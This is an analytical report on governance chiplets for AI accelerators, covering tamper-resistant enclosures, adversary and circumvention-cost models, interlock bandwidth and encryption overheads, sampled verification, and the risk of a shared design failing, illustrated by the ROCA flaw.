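An attacker who can work freely on an open package has a good chance of defeating any of these defences, so the flexHEG designs include a secure enclosure, which could surround one package, a server tray or an entire rack. Ansari notes that a single processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically than security blocks scattered across a die. The same is true of a chiplet.

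If each package is sealed separately, technicians can replace a failed one without opening its seal. A sealed rack would need spare accelerators inside or some trusted way to let technicians in. This difference matters because accelerators often fail. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

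Heat makes a package-sized enclosure difficult. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which must pass through the barrier. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The barrier must also detect intrusions. One method runs a fine mesh of conductors through the barrier and monitors the mesh for changes in electrical resistance, but the sensors need a battery to keep working when the power is off. Another method derives a secret key from the barrier's physical properties, so that any damage destroys the key. This needs no battery, but recreating the key might take seconds, which may be too slow to catch some attacks.

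Petrie and Aarne found four devices with strong enclosures on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. All four have the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. None has been publicly broken, though an older IBM device was. This record is only limited reassurance, because two experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that hardware companies rarely ask the leading research laboratories to test their products. One of them, a hardware security expert, also said that whenever the security community had got hold of a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for guarding keys, it had managed to break it. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find it difficult to estimate how much each additional device would cost to defeat.

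### What happened to the PC's security chip

PC makers have already tried both arrangements. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and records how a computer started up. TPMs were originally always separate chips, connected to the processor by wires on the motherboard (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023, *faulTPM*). In disk encryption, one of its main uses, the TPM holds the key to the disk and releases it only if the computer has started with the expected firmware and boot software, so a thief cannot load a modified system to read the files.

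The connection between the TPM and the processor was a weak point, because someone with physical access could read the key as it passed between them. Microsoft cited a published demonstration of this attack on BitLocker, its own disk encryption, when it announced Pluton, a security processor inside the CPU, in November 2020, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Pluton Processors* (2020). Microsoft said that attackers could also modify information in transit, and that building security into the CPU would remove that channel. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm said they would work with Microsoft on Pluton, and Microsoft's *Chip to cloud security* (2022) announced one of the first PCs to include it, a Lenovo with an AMD processor.

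Microsoft first used the Pluton design in the Xbox One games console in 2013. A console maker has to protect its security hardware from owners who want to run copied games, which is closer to the problem of AI oversight than protecting a stolen laptop is.

CPU makers had also introduced "firmware TPMs", which run as software in a protected part of the processor. To listen to one, an attacker would have to probe wires inside the die. Jacob and colleagues expected that to be costly and knew of nobody who had done it. In *Acer Pluton-powered TravelMate devices are here*, Microsoft likewise says that putting Pluton on the same die as the CPU makes physical attacks "substantially more complex and costly".

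But Jacob and colleagues compromised AMD's firmware TPM without listening to any wires. They attacked the secure processor that runs it and extracted a secret unique to that chip, which gave them access to everything the TPM protected. An attacker would need two to three hours with the computer. The attack exposed more than eavesdropping on a separate TPM, which reveals only what passes over the connection. Adding a PIN gave BitLocker some protection, depending on how complex the PIN was. The team did not attack Pluton, so the result does not show that Pluton has the same flaw.

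The TPM's history supports the objection to a separate die, though not as strongly as Microsoft's announcement alone would suggest. Attackers exploited the exposed connection, and moving the TPM onto the processor removed it. But the on-die version then depended on the processor's protected environment, and that environment's security failed. Separate TPMs have some tamper resistance of their own, and Jacob and colleagues report that people consider them the most secure kind for that reason. A governance chiplet could combine purpose-built protection with an encrypted link. The link would also run inside a package instead of across a motherboard, but nobody has measured how much harder that would make an attack.

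*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping AI hardware and verification hardware apart so that each can specialize. It calls hardware security problems "uniquely severe" for verification on the AI chip itself, because stronger security might require delaying or replacing the whole chip, against the vendor's commercial interests. A chiplet would separate the two only partly. Engineers could strengthen it without redesigning the compute die, but it would still share the accelerator's package and depend on the same assembly schedule.

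A PC's TPM can authenticate the machine, but it does not gate the processor. Although Windows 11 requires a TPM, the same processor can run a different operating system without one. A thief who wants the laptop and not its files can ignore the TPM. An owner who wants to use an accelerator against the rules could similarly ignore a governance chiplet, unless the chiplet controls something the accelerator needs.

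### Three adversaries

How strong the chiplet must be depends on whether its owner has to keep an attack secret, as a company breaking its own country's rules would. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew might report it, although they note that dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The company could tamper with a handful of accelerators and claim to have lost them. If it tampered with thousands, random inspections would probably find broken seals, and the regulator could fine or prosecute it. Tamper evidence may therefore be enough against such a company, even if a skilled engineer could defeat the chiplet in an afternoon.

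A state that secretly cheats on a treaty is more dangerous. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and it has more practice in keeping secrets. It might also have helped to design the chiplet or the enclosure and left a weakness that only its own engineers know about. But because such a state still wants the other parties to believe that it is complying, Ansari argues that the hardware should be tamper-evident, like the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and does not have to be tamper-proof. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals can be broken, but they think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Even good seals would not help with accelerators in a facility that the state had never declared, so inspectors would also need intelligence about where accelerators are.

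Tamper evidence does not work against a state that openly abandons the agreement, because the state could expel the inspectors and put thousands of engineers to work on the accelerators it already holds. Stopping it requires gating and an enclosure that destroys the accelerator when somebody breaks in. Even these may only delay the state, which would help other governments a lot if the delay lasted a year but very little if it lasted two weeks. With seven-day licences, the accelerators would stop within about a week of the other governments refusing to sign new ones. The length of the delay would then depend mainly on how many accelerators the state's engineers could unlock each month.

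Buyers of smuggled accelerators operate in secret, as a cheating company does, but they never have to show the hardware to an inspector, so broken seals would not deter them. A chiplet meant to stop smuggling would therefore also need gating, though it would usually have to withstand less capable attackers than a state.

### The cost of unlocking many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne do not ask for perfect security. They want circumvention to cost more than it is worth for most actors in most circumstances. A simple formula helps to show which costs matter:

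Average cost per accelerator = F/N + c

F is the fixed cost of developing a working method, including research, equipment and the accelerators ruined in the process. N is the number of accelerators the attacker unlocks, and c is the cost of applying the method to each one. The figures below are invented, with F set at $50 million.

| Cost of each additional accelerator (c) | Average cost for 10,000 | Average cost for 100,000 | Total cost for 100,000 |
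|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $7,000 | $2,500 | $250 million |
| $20,000 | $25,000 | $20,500 | $2.05 billion |

The fixed cost adds $5,000 to each accelerator when the attacker unlocks 10,000, but only $500 when the attacker unlocks 100,000. Making the method much harder to discover therefore does little to prevent large-scale evasion. For 100,000 accelerators, a tenfold increase in the fixed cost, to $500 million, would raise the average cost from $2,500 to $7,000. A tenfold increase in the $2,000 cost per accelerator would instead raise the average to $20,500. A flaw in the chiplet's firmware could be the worst case for the defender, because an attacker might exploit it with a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

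The comparison with laptops also fails here, because a thief who wants the files on one computer pays F + c once and may need nothing more. Petrie and Aarne point out that stealing sensitive data might require breaking into a single device, whereas escaping a licensing scheme might require modifying thousands or millions. A chiplet that experts can defeat in a laboratory could therefore still be useful if they have to repeat the expensive part of the work on every accelerator.

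The formula also gives the number of chips a given budget could unlock. Petrie wants to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. With F at $50 million, such a project could unlock 475,000 accelerators at $2,000 each, or 47,500 at $20,000 each. To hold it to 10,000, the designers would have to raise c to $95,000, which is a demanding target for an enclosure around one package.

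Destroying the accelerator when an attack fails is one way to raise c. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt costs $2,000 and works four times in five, and that a failure ruins an accelerator worth $30,000. Counting the ruined accelerators, the attacker spends an average of $8,000 per attempt, or $10,000 per accelerator unlocked. If only half the attempts work, the cost per unlocked accelerator rises to $34,000. A tamper response can therefore discourage large-scale attacks even if it sometimes fails.

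Money may not be the main limit for a state, which might not be able to buy more accelerators at any price. Unlocking the ones it has would also take time and equipment. If each took three hours, about as long as the attack on AMD's firmware TPM, 100,000 accelerators would take 300,000 hours. That is about 34 years of continuous work at one workbench, or about four months at 100. An attack on a sealed accelerator might take far longer or require scarcer tools, and designers should try to ensure that it does.

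A common chiplet would also increase N, because a method that defeated it might work on every vendor's accelerators. If each vendor used a different security design, an attacker would have to pay F again for each vendor.

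## What the chiplet could observe, and what it would cost

A governance chiplet that only identified its accelerator and checked a weekly licence would exchange a few kilobytes a week, consisting of a random number, some firmware fingerprints and a few signatures. Nvidia's current Rubin accelerator can move that much data in or out of its memory in less than a nanosecond. Checking what the accelerator computes takes far more data, because the chiplet needs access to memory, instructions or network traffic. Its cost depends mostly on how much of this data it has to handle.

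Alongside its main data lanes, a UCIe link already has a "sideband", a slower channel for small control messages. According to SemiWiki's *UCIe 3.0 Wiki*, version 3.0 lets the sideband reach up to 100 millimetres and gives urgent messages priority. A licensing chiplet could use only the sideband and sit well away from the crowded edges of the compute die. Version 3.0 also adds signals for slowing or shutting down the whole package in an emergency. A governance chiplet might use them to enforce a licence, provided the compute die acted on them.

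### What each position could observe

The table compares five places to put the checking hardware. Only the first two would normally involve a separate governance chiplet. The other three are alternative ways to do the same job.

| Position | What it could observe | Could the compute die mislead it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chiplet beside the data path | Firmware fingerprints, performance counters and anything else the compute die reports, plus power draw if it has its own sensor | Yes, except about total power draw |
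| Chiplet on the data path (interlock) | All data and instructions on the path it guards | Not about that traffic, but possibly about work inside the die |
| Base die of a memory stack | Every read and write to that stack | Not about what it stores, but the compute die could disguise the data first |
| Network controller | Traffic to other servers, and memory contents through direct reads | Not about network traffic, but an attacker could falsify the memory reads |
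| Server management module | Power draw, board status and possibly memory contents | Yes, except about total power draw |

A chiplet beside the data path is the cheapest arrangement. It could collect performance counters over a slow link, since reading 1,000 eight-byte counters 1,000 times a second produces only 8 megabytes a second. O'Gara and colleagues match several such counts to kinds of work. For example, heavy use of the floating-point units points to high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and heavy traffic between accelerators points to a job running on many of them at once. But the compute die supplies the counts, so they are only as trustworthy as the die. A direct measurement of power is harder to fake, although an owner could obscure the pattern by running pointless calculations alongside the real work.

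An interlock gets its information from the traffic itself. Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to build one: as a design block on the compute die, as a chiplet beside it, as part of the memory, or as a relay in the network. An interlock's main strength is showing how accelerators work together. A single accelerator in a huge training run multiplies matrices, as it would in many harmless jobs, and only the traffic between accelerators reveals the size of the run.

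Interlocks could also control which accelerators exchange data. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator declares which accelerators need to communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys, or asks an outside authority to approve the list. It then creates a key for its outgoing traffic and sends that key, encrypted, to the approved partners. Any other accelerator receives only scrambled data. Each accelerator uses the same outgoing key for all its partners, which saves effort, but an attacker who broke into one accelerator could read or fake messages from every accelerator that had sent it a key.

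The same traffic could carry the operation counts that the 2024 flexHEG report proposed using to cap training runs. Each interlock would keep a separate count for every accelerator that contributed to its data, because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when the two had performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that separate counts for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

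A developer might try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for incoming data, or that the system could delay it. If each run had to stop at 10^26 operations and its output could not return for three months, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10^27. The interlock also has to measure how many operations its accelerator has performed, which it cannot do from traffic alone. It could use performance counters, the instructions sent to the accelerator, or an estimate from power draw, so an interlock reduces but does not eliminate the need to trust the compute die.

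The base die at the bottom of each memory stack is another good place to monitor the accelerator, because the weights and intermediate results pass through it. Petrie and Aarne think a processor there could take snapshots of memory and recheck some of the accelerator's calculations. Memory makers are also starting to customize this die. A company announcement republished by TechPowerUp describes a custom base die that connects to the compute die through UCIe and reuses die edge that other connections already occupy. However, each accelerator has several memory stacks, and each base die would handle only part of the data. The compute die could also encrypt its data before storing it, unless the rules required the keys to be disclosed.

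The network controller is easier to change. Petrie and Aarne point out that Amazon already installs its own controllers in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. But accelerators inside these racks exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's separate high-speed connection, and use the network controllers to reach other racks. A job that fits in one rack could therefore send almost none of its intermediate results through the controllers. O'Gara and colleagues add that a controller receives information only about the devices directly connected to it, so an overseer would have to combine many reports to work out a cluster's layout.

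Network controllers and server management modules can both read accelerator memory over PCIe if the system allows it. Those reads may pass through several components that an attacker could tamper with. Petrie and Aarne also noted in 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing mode blocked direct reads by outside devices. Management modules already have access to power measurements.

A chiplet in any of these positions can reach less than a processor on the compute die. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small management processors on each of its GPUs, and one of them has "full access to everything in the GPU", including the memory controllers. The advantage of a separate chiplet is that outsiders can inspect its design. AMD's anchor chiplet is an intermediate case. AMD says the anchor might manage communication with other chiplets and with external memory, which would put it roughly where an interlock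 needs to be, but it is AMD's own part rather than a standard one shared between vendors.

### How much traffic an interlock would carry

An 800-gigabit network controller carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. In Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, which uses controllers of that speed, each accelerator exchanges about 8 terabytes a second with its memory, 80 times as much. Its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, nine times the controller's rate.

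The gap between memory and network bandwidth has since widened. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) gives each Rubin accelerator about 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 3.6 terabytes a second over NVLink. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives it 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second of network bandwidth. An interlock just fast enough for Blackwell Ultra's memory would handle little more than a third of Rubin's memory bandwidth. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an interlock may need an upgrade whenever the accelerator gets faster, whereas a passive monitor can stay the same for longer.

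The traffic also has to get on and off the dies. Side-by-side dies connect along their edges, called the "shoreline", and an accelerator has little edge to spare. Debendra Das Sharma, who chairs the UCIe Consortium, told The Next Platform that many applications are "shoreline-constrained" and that the problem is much more pronounced in AI and high-performance computing (*UCI-Express Cranks Up Chiplet Interconnect Speeds*, 2025).

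UCIe 3.0 doubles the maximum speed of each lane from 32 to 64 gigabits a second, according to the UCIe Consortium. At 32 gigabits, the chip-design company Global Unichip reported 5 terabits (0.625 terabytes) a second in each direction per millimetre of die edge, in an announcement republished by TechPowerUp. The table applies this density to Rubin, ignoring protocol overhead and assuming that doubling the lane speed doubles the density. It also allows for moments when all the memory traffic flows one way.

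| Traffic through the interlock | Peak rate in one direction | Die edge at 32 gigabits per lane | Die edge at 64 gigabits per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.2 TB/s | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm |
| NVLink | 1.8 TB/s | 2.9 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Memory | 22 TB/s | 35 mm | 18 mm |

The network traffic would fit easily. Memory traffic at the older speed would need more than about 33 millimetres of edge, the longest side of the largest die that standard chipmaking equipment can print. The interlock would need that much edge on two sides, one facing the compute die and one facing the memory. Designers could instead put a smaller interlock beside each memory stack, but every package would then contain several governance chiplets.

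These speeds would probably rule out the older manufacturing processes that make separate silicon attractive. Global Unichip made its test chip on one of TSMC's most advanced processes.

Encrypting the traffic adds more work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a standard method, AES-GCM, takes roughly 75 operations per byte. They compare this with the 1.98 × 10^15 simple integer operations that an H100 can perform each second:

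Share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

The result is about 0.5% for the H100's 128 gigabytes a second of PCIe traffic, 3% for 900 gigabytes a second of NVLink traffic, and 11% for 3 terabytes a second of memory traffic. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and purpose-built circuits could be more efficient. The H100 already has such circuits for PCIe, although Nvidia's implementation adds some delay. The circuit can do much of the encryption work before the data arrives by preparing a stream of scrambling bits, which it can then combine with the data almost instantly.

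Petrie and Aarne would prefer that the guarantee processor not handle high-speed traffic itself. Existing hardware would move and encrypt the data, while the guarantee processor would control the keys and read from a buffer on the data path. This design would be much easier to build, but reviewers would have to trust that the buffer contained an accurate copy of the traffic.

### Checking a sample

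Rechecking a small, random share of the work would need much less bandwidth than relaying all of it. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of Blackwell's 192 processing units. It would choose some results at random, fetch their inputs, redo the calculations and compare the answers.

One unit's share of Blackwell Ultra's memory traffic would be 8 terabytes a second divided by 192, or about 42 gigabytes a second. That is less than half of what an 800-gigabit network controller carries. The real figure could be higher because several units often use the same inputs, and the checker would have to fetch its own copy. The checker would also be hard to make on a process many generations older.

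Sampling works well against an owner who cheats often, but it would almost certainly miss a single false result. Suppose one of the 192 units returns a false result in every round of work, and the checker picks one unit at random each round. The checker would miss the false result in a single round 99.5% of the time, but the chance of missing it 1,000 times in a row is only about 0.5%. A developer could therefore hardly falsify a whole training run this way.

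The checker can repeat only declared work, so more checking would not solve every problem. If an owner claims that an accelerator is idle 40% of the time but secretly uses it during those hours, every declared result will still be correct. Detecting the extra work would require measuring power or running time. The checker also needs true inputs, which a dishonest compute die might not supply, and a complete account of any internal state that affects the result.

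Recording the declared work would also take a lot of storage. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs ten kernels (small programs that each perform one step of the work) a second, and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce a gigabyte of records a second, and a million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes a second, too much for one device to store. The guarantee processors would have to divide the records among themselves and exchange summaries.

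Interlocks can also authenticate only a sample of network traffic. In another scheme from Petrie and Aarne, two interlocks share a secret random seed that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication code. The other blocks carry dummy codes that look the same, and the receiver checks only some of the genuine ones. If the interlocks authenticate one block in 100, they need about a hundredth of the cryptographic work. The data is no longer confidential, though, and an attacker who changes a single block will probably go undetected. The most important messages, such as the operation counts, could always carry a genuine code.

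Memory snapshots would require even less continuous work. The security hardware would store fingerprints of the accelerator's memory at random moments. During a later audit, the developer would have to produce full copies of the memory that matched the fingerprints, along with the code and data needed to show how each copy led to the next. This could expose trade secrets to the auditor and take a lot of skilled labour. Auditors would also find violations only after they had happened, so snapshots suit verification better than licensing.

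A cheaper chiplet could try to classify the workload from its power draw, memory use and communication patterns. Petrie and Aarne warn that an owner who did not mind being detected could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until the classifier accepted it. This would be riskier for an owner who needed to stay hidden, since overseers could save the measurements and re-examine them years later with a better classifier.

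### The security helper chiplet study

The closest published analysis of the cost of a separate security die is about general-purpose processors. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) compares three ways to add security to a chip: building it into one large die, building it into each of several chiplets, or putting it in a dedicated security chiplet.

For a single die, the manufacturing cost of security is:

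C_security = SAR × (C_wafer ÷ N_chip) ÷ Y_chip

SAR is the share of the die's area that security takes up. C_wafer is the cost of a wafer, the silicon disc from which the factory cuts the dies. N_chip is the largest number of dies that fit on the wafer, and Y_chip is the yield, the share of those dies that work. Security that takes up 1% of a die therefore accounts for 1% of the cost of each working die.

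For chiplets on an interposer, the cost of the whole package is:

C_package = C_int + the sum, over all n chiplets, of (C_i + C_assembly,i) ÷ (Y_bond,i)^pc

- C_int is the cost of the interposer.
- C_i is the cost of making chiplet number i.
- C_assembly,i is the cost of handling that chiplet and placing it on the interposer.
- Y_bond,i acts as the yield of a single connection when the factory bonds the chiplet to the interposer.
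- pc is the number of input and output connections on the chiplet.

The number of connections matters because a chiplet usually needs all of them to work. If each had a 99.9999% chance of working (an invented figure), a chiplet with 100 connections would bond successfully 99.99% of the time, but one with 10,000 would do so only 99% of the time.

Aghanoury and colleagues estimate the number of connections by multiplying the security chiplet's area by a "security I/O ratio". They set this ratio at around 0.1 for features such as encryption engines, which need a lot of logic but few connections, and around 10 for monitors that watch data buses, memory addresses or performance counters. A licensing chiplet resembles an encryption engine, while a workload checker resembles a monitor and would need about 100 times as many connections for the same area.

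Engineering costs follow a third formula:

Engineering cost per chip ≈ (C_nre ÷ V_chip) × (ku + r(1 − u))

C_nre is the basic one-time cost of a design on a given manufacturing process, and V_chip is the number of chips the company spreads it over. There are k design variants, and u is the fraction of the engineering they cannot share. The last term, r, measures how hard the design is to reuse and rises with chip area. The study sets u at 10% and r at 1. Moving from one variant to seven then raises the multiplier only from 1 to 1.6, whereas it would rise to 7 if the variants could share no engineering.

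The study models a range of products that starts with a 20-square-millimetre chip and adds 10 square millimetres for each new variant. The chiplet version is cheaper in total with more than six variants. In a separate comparison of nine configurations, Aghanoury and colleagues assume a 7-nanometre process for security built into the main logic and a 65-nanometre process for dedicated security chiplets, with one security chiplet for every three ordinary ones. A mature process has cheaper wafers and usually a better yield, so manufacturers can make a small security chiplet without paying for the most advanced process.

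The study's result looks encouraging for a common governance chiplet, which would easily go into more than six accelerator designs, but the chiplet would save much less than the study's model estimates. The model assumes that each single-die design bears the full cost of engineering, whereas Caliptra's vendors share the code and pay mainly to integrate it. The modelled chips are also far smaller than an accelerator, and most of the accelerators that would carry the chiplet already have an interposer.

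Aghanoury and colleagues also simulated the effect on speed, using standard processor benchmarks. They inserted a delay of 2 or 8 clock cycles at each instruction that needed a security check. One set of tests delayed a relatively rare instruction, the return from a subroutine, and another delayed a common one, the conditional branch. The results favoured keeping frequent checks on the main die and moving infrequent ones to a security chiplet.

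The same division makes sense for AI oversight, although the simulation gives no figure for it. At 1.5 gigahertz, 8 cycles last about 5 nanoseconds, which would make no difference to a weekly licence check. Accelerators also handle delays differently from ordinary processors. They keep many operations in progress at once, so they can often hide a short delay, but they are much more sensitive to a loss of bandwidth.

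### Adding up the costs

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate extra costs of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. For a $30,000 accelerator, that would be $300 to $600, $1,500, or $6,000.

Design costs are large in total but small for each accelerator. If the whole system cost $100 million to develop, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range, and a million accelerators used it, the cost would be $100 each. Vendors would also have to adapt their own packages. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play* reports that, apart from the memory, all the chiplets in a package today come from the same company. A product marketing director at the chip-design software company Cadence told the publication that start-up, debugging and security functions make every chiplet "a mini-SoC", a small but complete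 system. The industry is still developing shared rules for matters such as chiplet identity, start-up order and power delivery, so the first governance chiplet would probably need a lot of custom work. AMD's plan to accept outside chiplets that follow UCIe would reduce that work.

The silicon itself should be cheap if the chiplet only handles identity and licences. Caliptra fits in about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern process, and an equivalent on an older process would still be a very small die. A workload checker would need much more area, and an interlock would need area for its connections as well as its logic.

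Packaging adds the cost of testing the chiplet, placing it and finding space for it on the interposer. Yield losses could add more. The package formula includes the loss of the chiplet when a bond fails, but in an accelerator the failure might also ruin the compute dies and memory. If those parts cost $5,000 and the governance chiplet spoiled 1% of packages, the loss would add about $50 to the cost of each good accelerator, quite possibly more than the chiplet's own price. A chiplet with few connections would spoil far fewer packages.

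AMD warns that moving data between chiplets can take more power than moving it within a die. Assuming an extra crossing uses half a picojoule per bit, relaying Rubin's full memory traffic would take about 88 watts. The accelerator would have to draw 4,400 watts for that to be only 2% of its power. Relaying the network traffic in both directions would take less than 2 watts.

Even a small slowdown could cost more than the chiplet itself. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, a 1% slowdown wastes the computing power of 1,000 accelerators, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. A chiplet that added $100 to the price of each accelerator would cost $10 million across the fleet.

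False alarms would also be a burden. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low rate of them could disrupt training on thousands of chips. If each chiplet wrongly stopped its accelerator an average of once every 100 years, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have nearly three false stops a day.

On these estimates, a chiplet for identity and licensing could plausibly stay within the 1 to 2% overhead that developers might normally accept. An interlock on network traffic might too, since encrypting a similar amount of data would take only about 0.5% of an H100's computing power. The 3% overhead for encrypting NVLink would probably require regulation, and the 11% for memory would be acceptable only with high-level support, unless dedicated circuits greatly reduced it. Encryption is also only part of the total overhead.

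None of these figures comes from a governance chiplet in a working AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne offer estimates, O'Gara and colleagues discuss costs without giving numbers, and Aghanoury and colleagues and Nabeel and colleagues simulated other kinds of processor. Such a measurement matters little for a chiplet that exchanges a few kilobytes a week, but without one it is unclear whether an interlock on the memory path would be practical.

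## Whether one shared design would be a single point of failure

If every accelerator contained the same governance chiplet, one serious flaw could defeat the controls on all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it can affect any devices that share a design or a key. This is a drawback of standardization. But some of the dangers of a common chiplet come from central control of the licences, and those would remain even if each vendor had its own design.

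### Four kinds of failure

The chiplet's design could contain a mistake that lets owners escape the controls or an attacker stop accelerators whose owners have done nothing wrong. Somebody could steal the keys that sign licences and updates, or the officials who hold them could misuse them. A designer or a factory could add a hidden function. Even without an attacker, a fault or a lost connection could stop legitimate work.

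| Failure | Effect of a common design | Effect of central control | What remains if each vendor has its own design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | Exposes every accelerator at once | Little | Flaws in each design and in any code the vendors share |
| Stolen or misused keys | Little, since the same chiplet can accept different keys | Exposes every accelerator that depends on the key | The whole problem, if one authority licenses all vendors |
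| Hidden function | Offers a bigger prize, but attracts more reviewers | Adds a route through signed updates | A separate risk in each design, with fewer reviewers for each |
| Fault or lost connection | Spreads faults in shared firmware | Lets one outage stop many accelerators | Lost connections, and each vendor's own faults |

Four vendors with different security designs still have a single point of failure if one authority signs all their licences with one key. A common chiplet could avoid this if the chips in each country or production batch accepted a different key.

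### The ROCA flaw

A flaw shared across security chips became public in October 2017. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. Anyone who had a device's public key could calculate its private key without touching the device. For 2,048-bit keys, a common length, the computing cost about $20,000 to $40,000 per key.

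The flaw was in a software library that many products shared. Generating RSA keys requires finding very large prime numbers, which is slow on a small chip. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* explains that the library used a faster method, which dated from 2000 and entered use about ten years later "after thorough reviews". The BSI, Germany's information security agency, certified the function without finding any mathematical weakness.

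*Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), puts the number of affected chips at 1 billion or more. They were in identity documents from at least ten other countries, including Austria, Brazil, Malaysia and Taiwan, and in bank cards and login tokens. Computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu had the flaw in their TPMs.

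Some of the products had passed evaluation at level EAL 5+ of Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories check security products. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, calls this "a pretty extensive certification". However, outsiders could not repeat the evaluation. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certified products, notes that the laboratories often keep their steps, tools and results confidential. Matyas (2023), one of ROCA's discoverers, says researchers in the industry must sign a non-disclosure agreement to see detailed specifications. His team discovered the flaw without access to the design, by generating large numbers of keys on the cards and studying their statistical patterns.

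Publishing the library would have let more mathematicians examine it, but might not have exposed the flaw, since Infineon's reviewers had access to the method and missed it. A higher certification level doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes either. *sec-certs* found almost no relationship between a product's level and its number of known vulnerabilities, though those in products with higher levels tended to be less severe. Certification later failed again. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by the BSI apparently contained another flaw, which could reveal a device's secret signing key, and needed recertification with updated software.

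### Warning and replacement

The discoverers told Infineon in early February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. In June an affected Austrian company sent all EU members a warning that named two vulnerable products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. According to the Postimees newspaper report *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Estonian officials looked at the warning and at first decided it did not concern their ID cards.

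*sec-certs* shows why the connection was easy to miss. Certificates often cite the certificates of a product's components, so the team could trace the two named products to their chips, and from those chips to more than 100 other certificates. Estonia's card was not among them because it used a different certified chip, even though that chip used the same vulnerable library.

The researchers told Estonia about the problem on 30 August, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with their cards. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) says the flaw affected about 800,000 cards, belonging to more than half the population. Engineers released a software update on 25 October. On 3 November the authorities suspended the certificates of the 760,000 cards that still needed it. Five weeks later, holders had updated 327,000 of them, or 43%. The government planned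 to revoke the rest on 1 April 2018, seven months after the researchers' warning and 14 months after they had found the flaw.

Estonia was better prepared than most. People could update their cards from home, and RIA says the damage would have been much worse if the cards had not contained several cryptographic libraries. Even so, *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) quotes recommendations that the country depend less on one identity platform and increase its capacity to update and replace cards.

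A data centre could update its accelerators' firmware much faster than a government can reach 760,000 people. But if the flaw is in the chiplet's permanent circuits and firmware cannot work around it, the owner would have to replace the whole accelerator.

The damage from a flaw like ROCA would also depend on whose key it weakened. If it affected the chiplets' own keys, an owner could forge attestations but not licences, and would have to pay to recover each chiplet's key separately. At ROCA's prices, each key would cost about as much as a $30,000 accelerator. If the authority's key had the same weakness, an attacker could pay to recover it once and then license every accelerator that accepted it.

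### One design or four

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a governance chiplet is to have a serious flaw, so suppose the chance is 10%. With one shared design, there is a 10% chance that every accelerator is vulnerable. With four vendors, each using its own design, and flaws that occur independently:

- Chance that all four designs are flawed = 0.1^4 = 0.0001, or 0.01%
- Chance that at least one is flawed = 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.344, or 34.4%

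Separate designs almost rule out a failure of every vendor's controls, but they more than triple the chance that at least one vendor's controls fail. This may suit a government worried about sabotage, since an attacker who found one flaw could stop only one vendor's accelerators. It is bad for a government trying to prevent evasion, because anyone who can choose a vendor will buy the accelerators with the broken controls. Each of the four designs would need a flaw rate of about 2.6% to bring the chance of at least one flaw back down to 10%.

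Shared scrutiny could improve the single design further. If four vendors and several governments combined their reviews and cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2%, the chance that the whole fleet is vulnerable would also be 2%. That is still 200 times the 0.01% chance that four independent designs would all be flawed.

Real designs are not independent, though, so 0.01% is far too optimistic. Vendors buy circuits from the same suppliers, follow the same standards and use the same design software. Several might adopt Caliptra's open code. Estonia's card and the products named in the Austrian warning also looked separate. *Chain of trust* (2024), which maps references between Common Criteria certificates, found that more than 10% of certified products rely on the security functions of a dozen chips. Its model of how vulnerabilities spread suggests that ROCA was not an outlier and that more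 such events are likely.

Suppose each of the four designs still has a 10% chance of a flaw, but they all include one library that has a 4% chance of introducing one. The rest of each design then has a 6.25% chance of a flaw, because 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.9, which is the chance that a design has no flaw.

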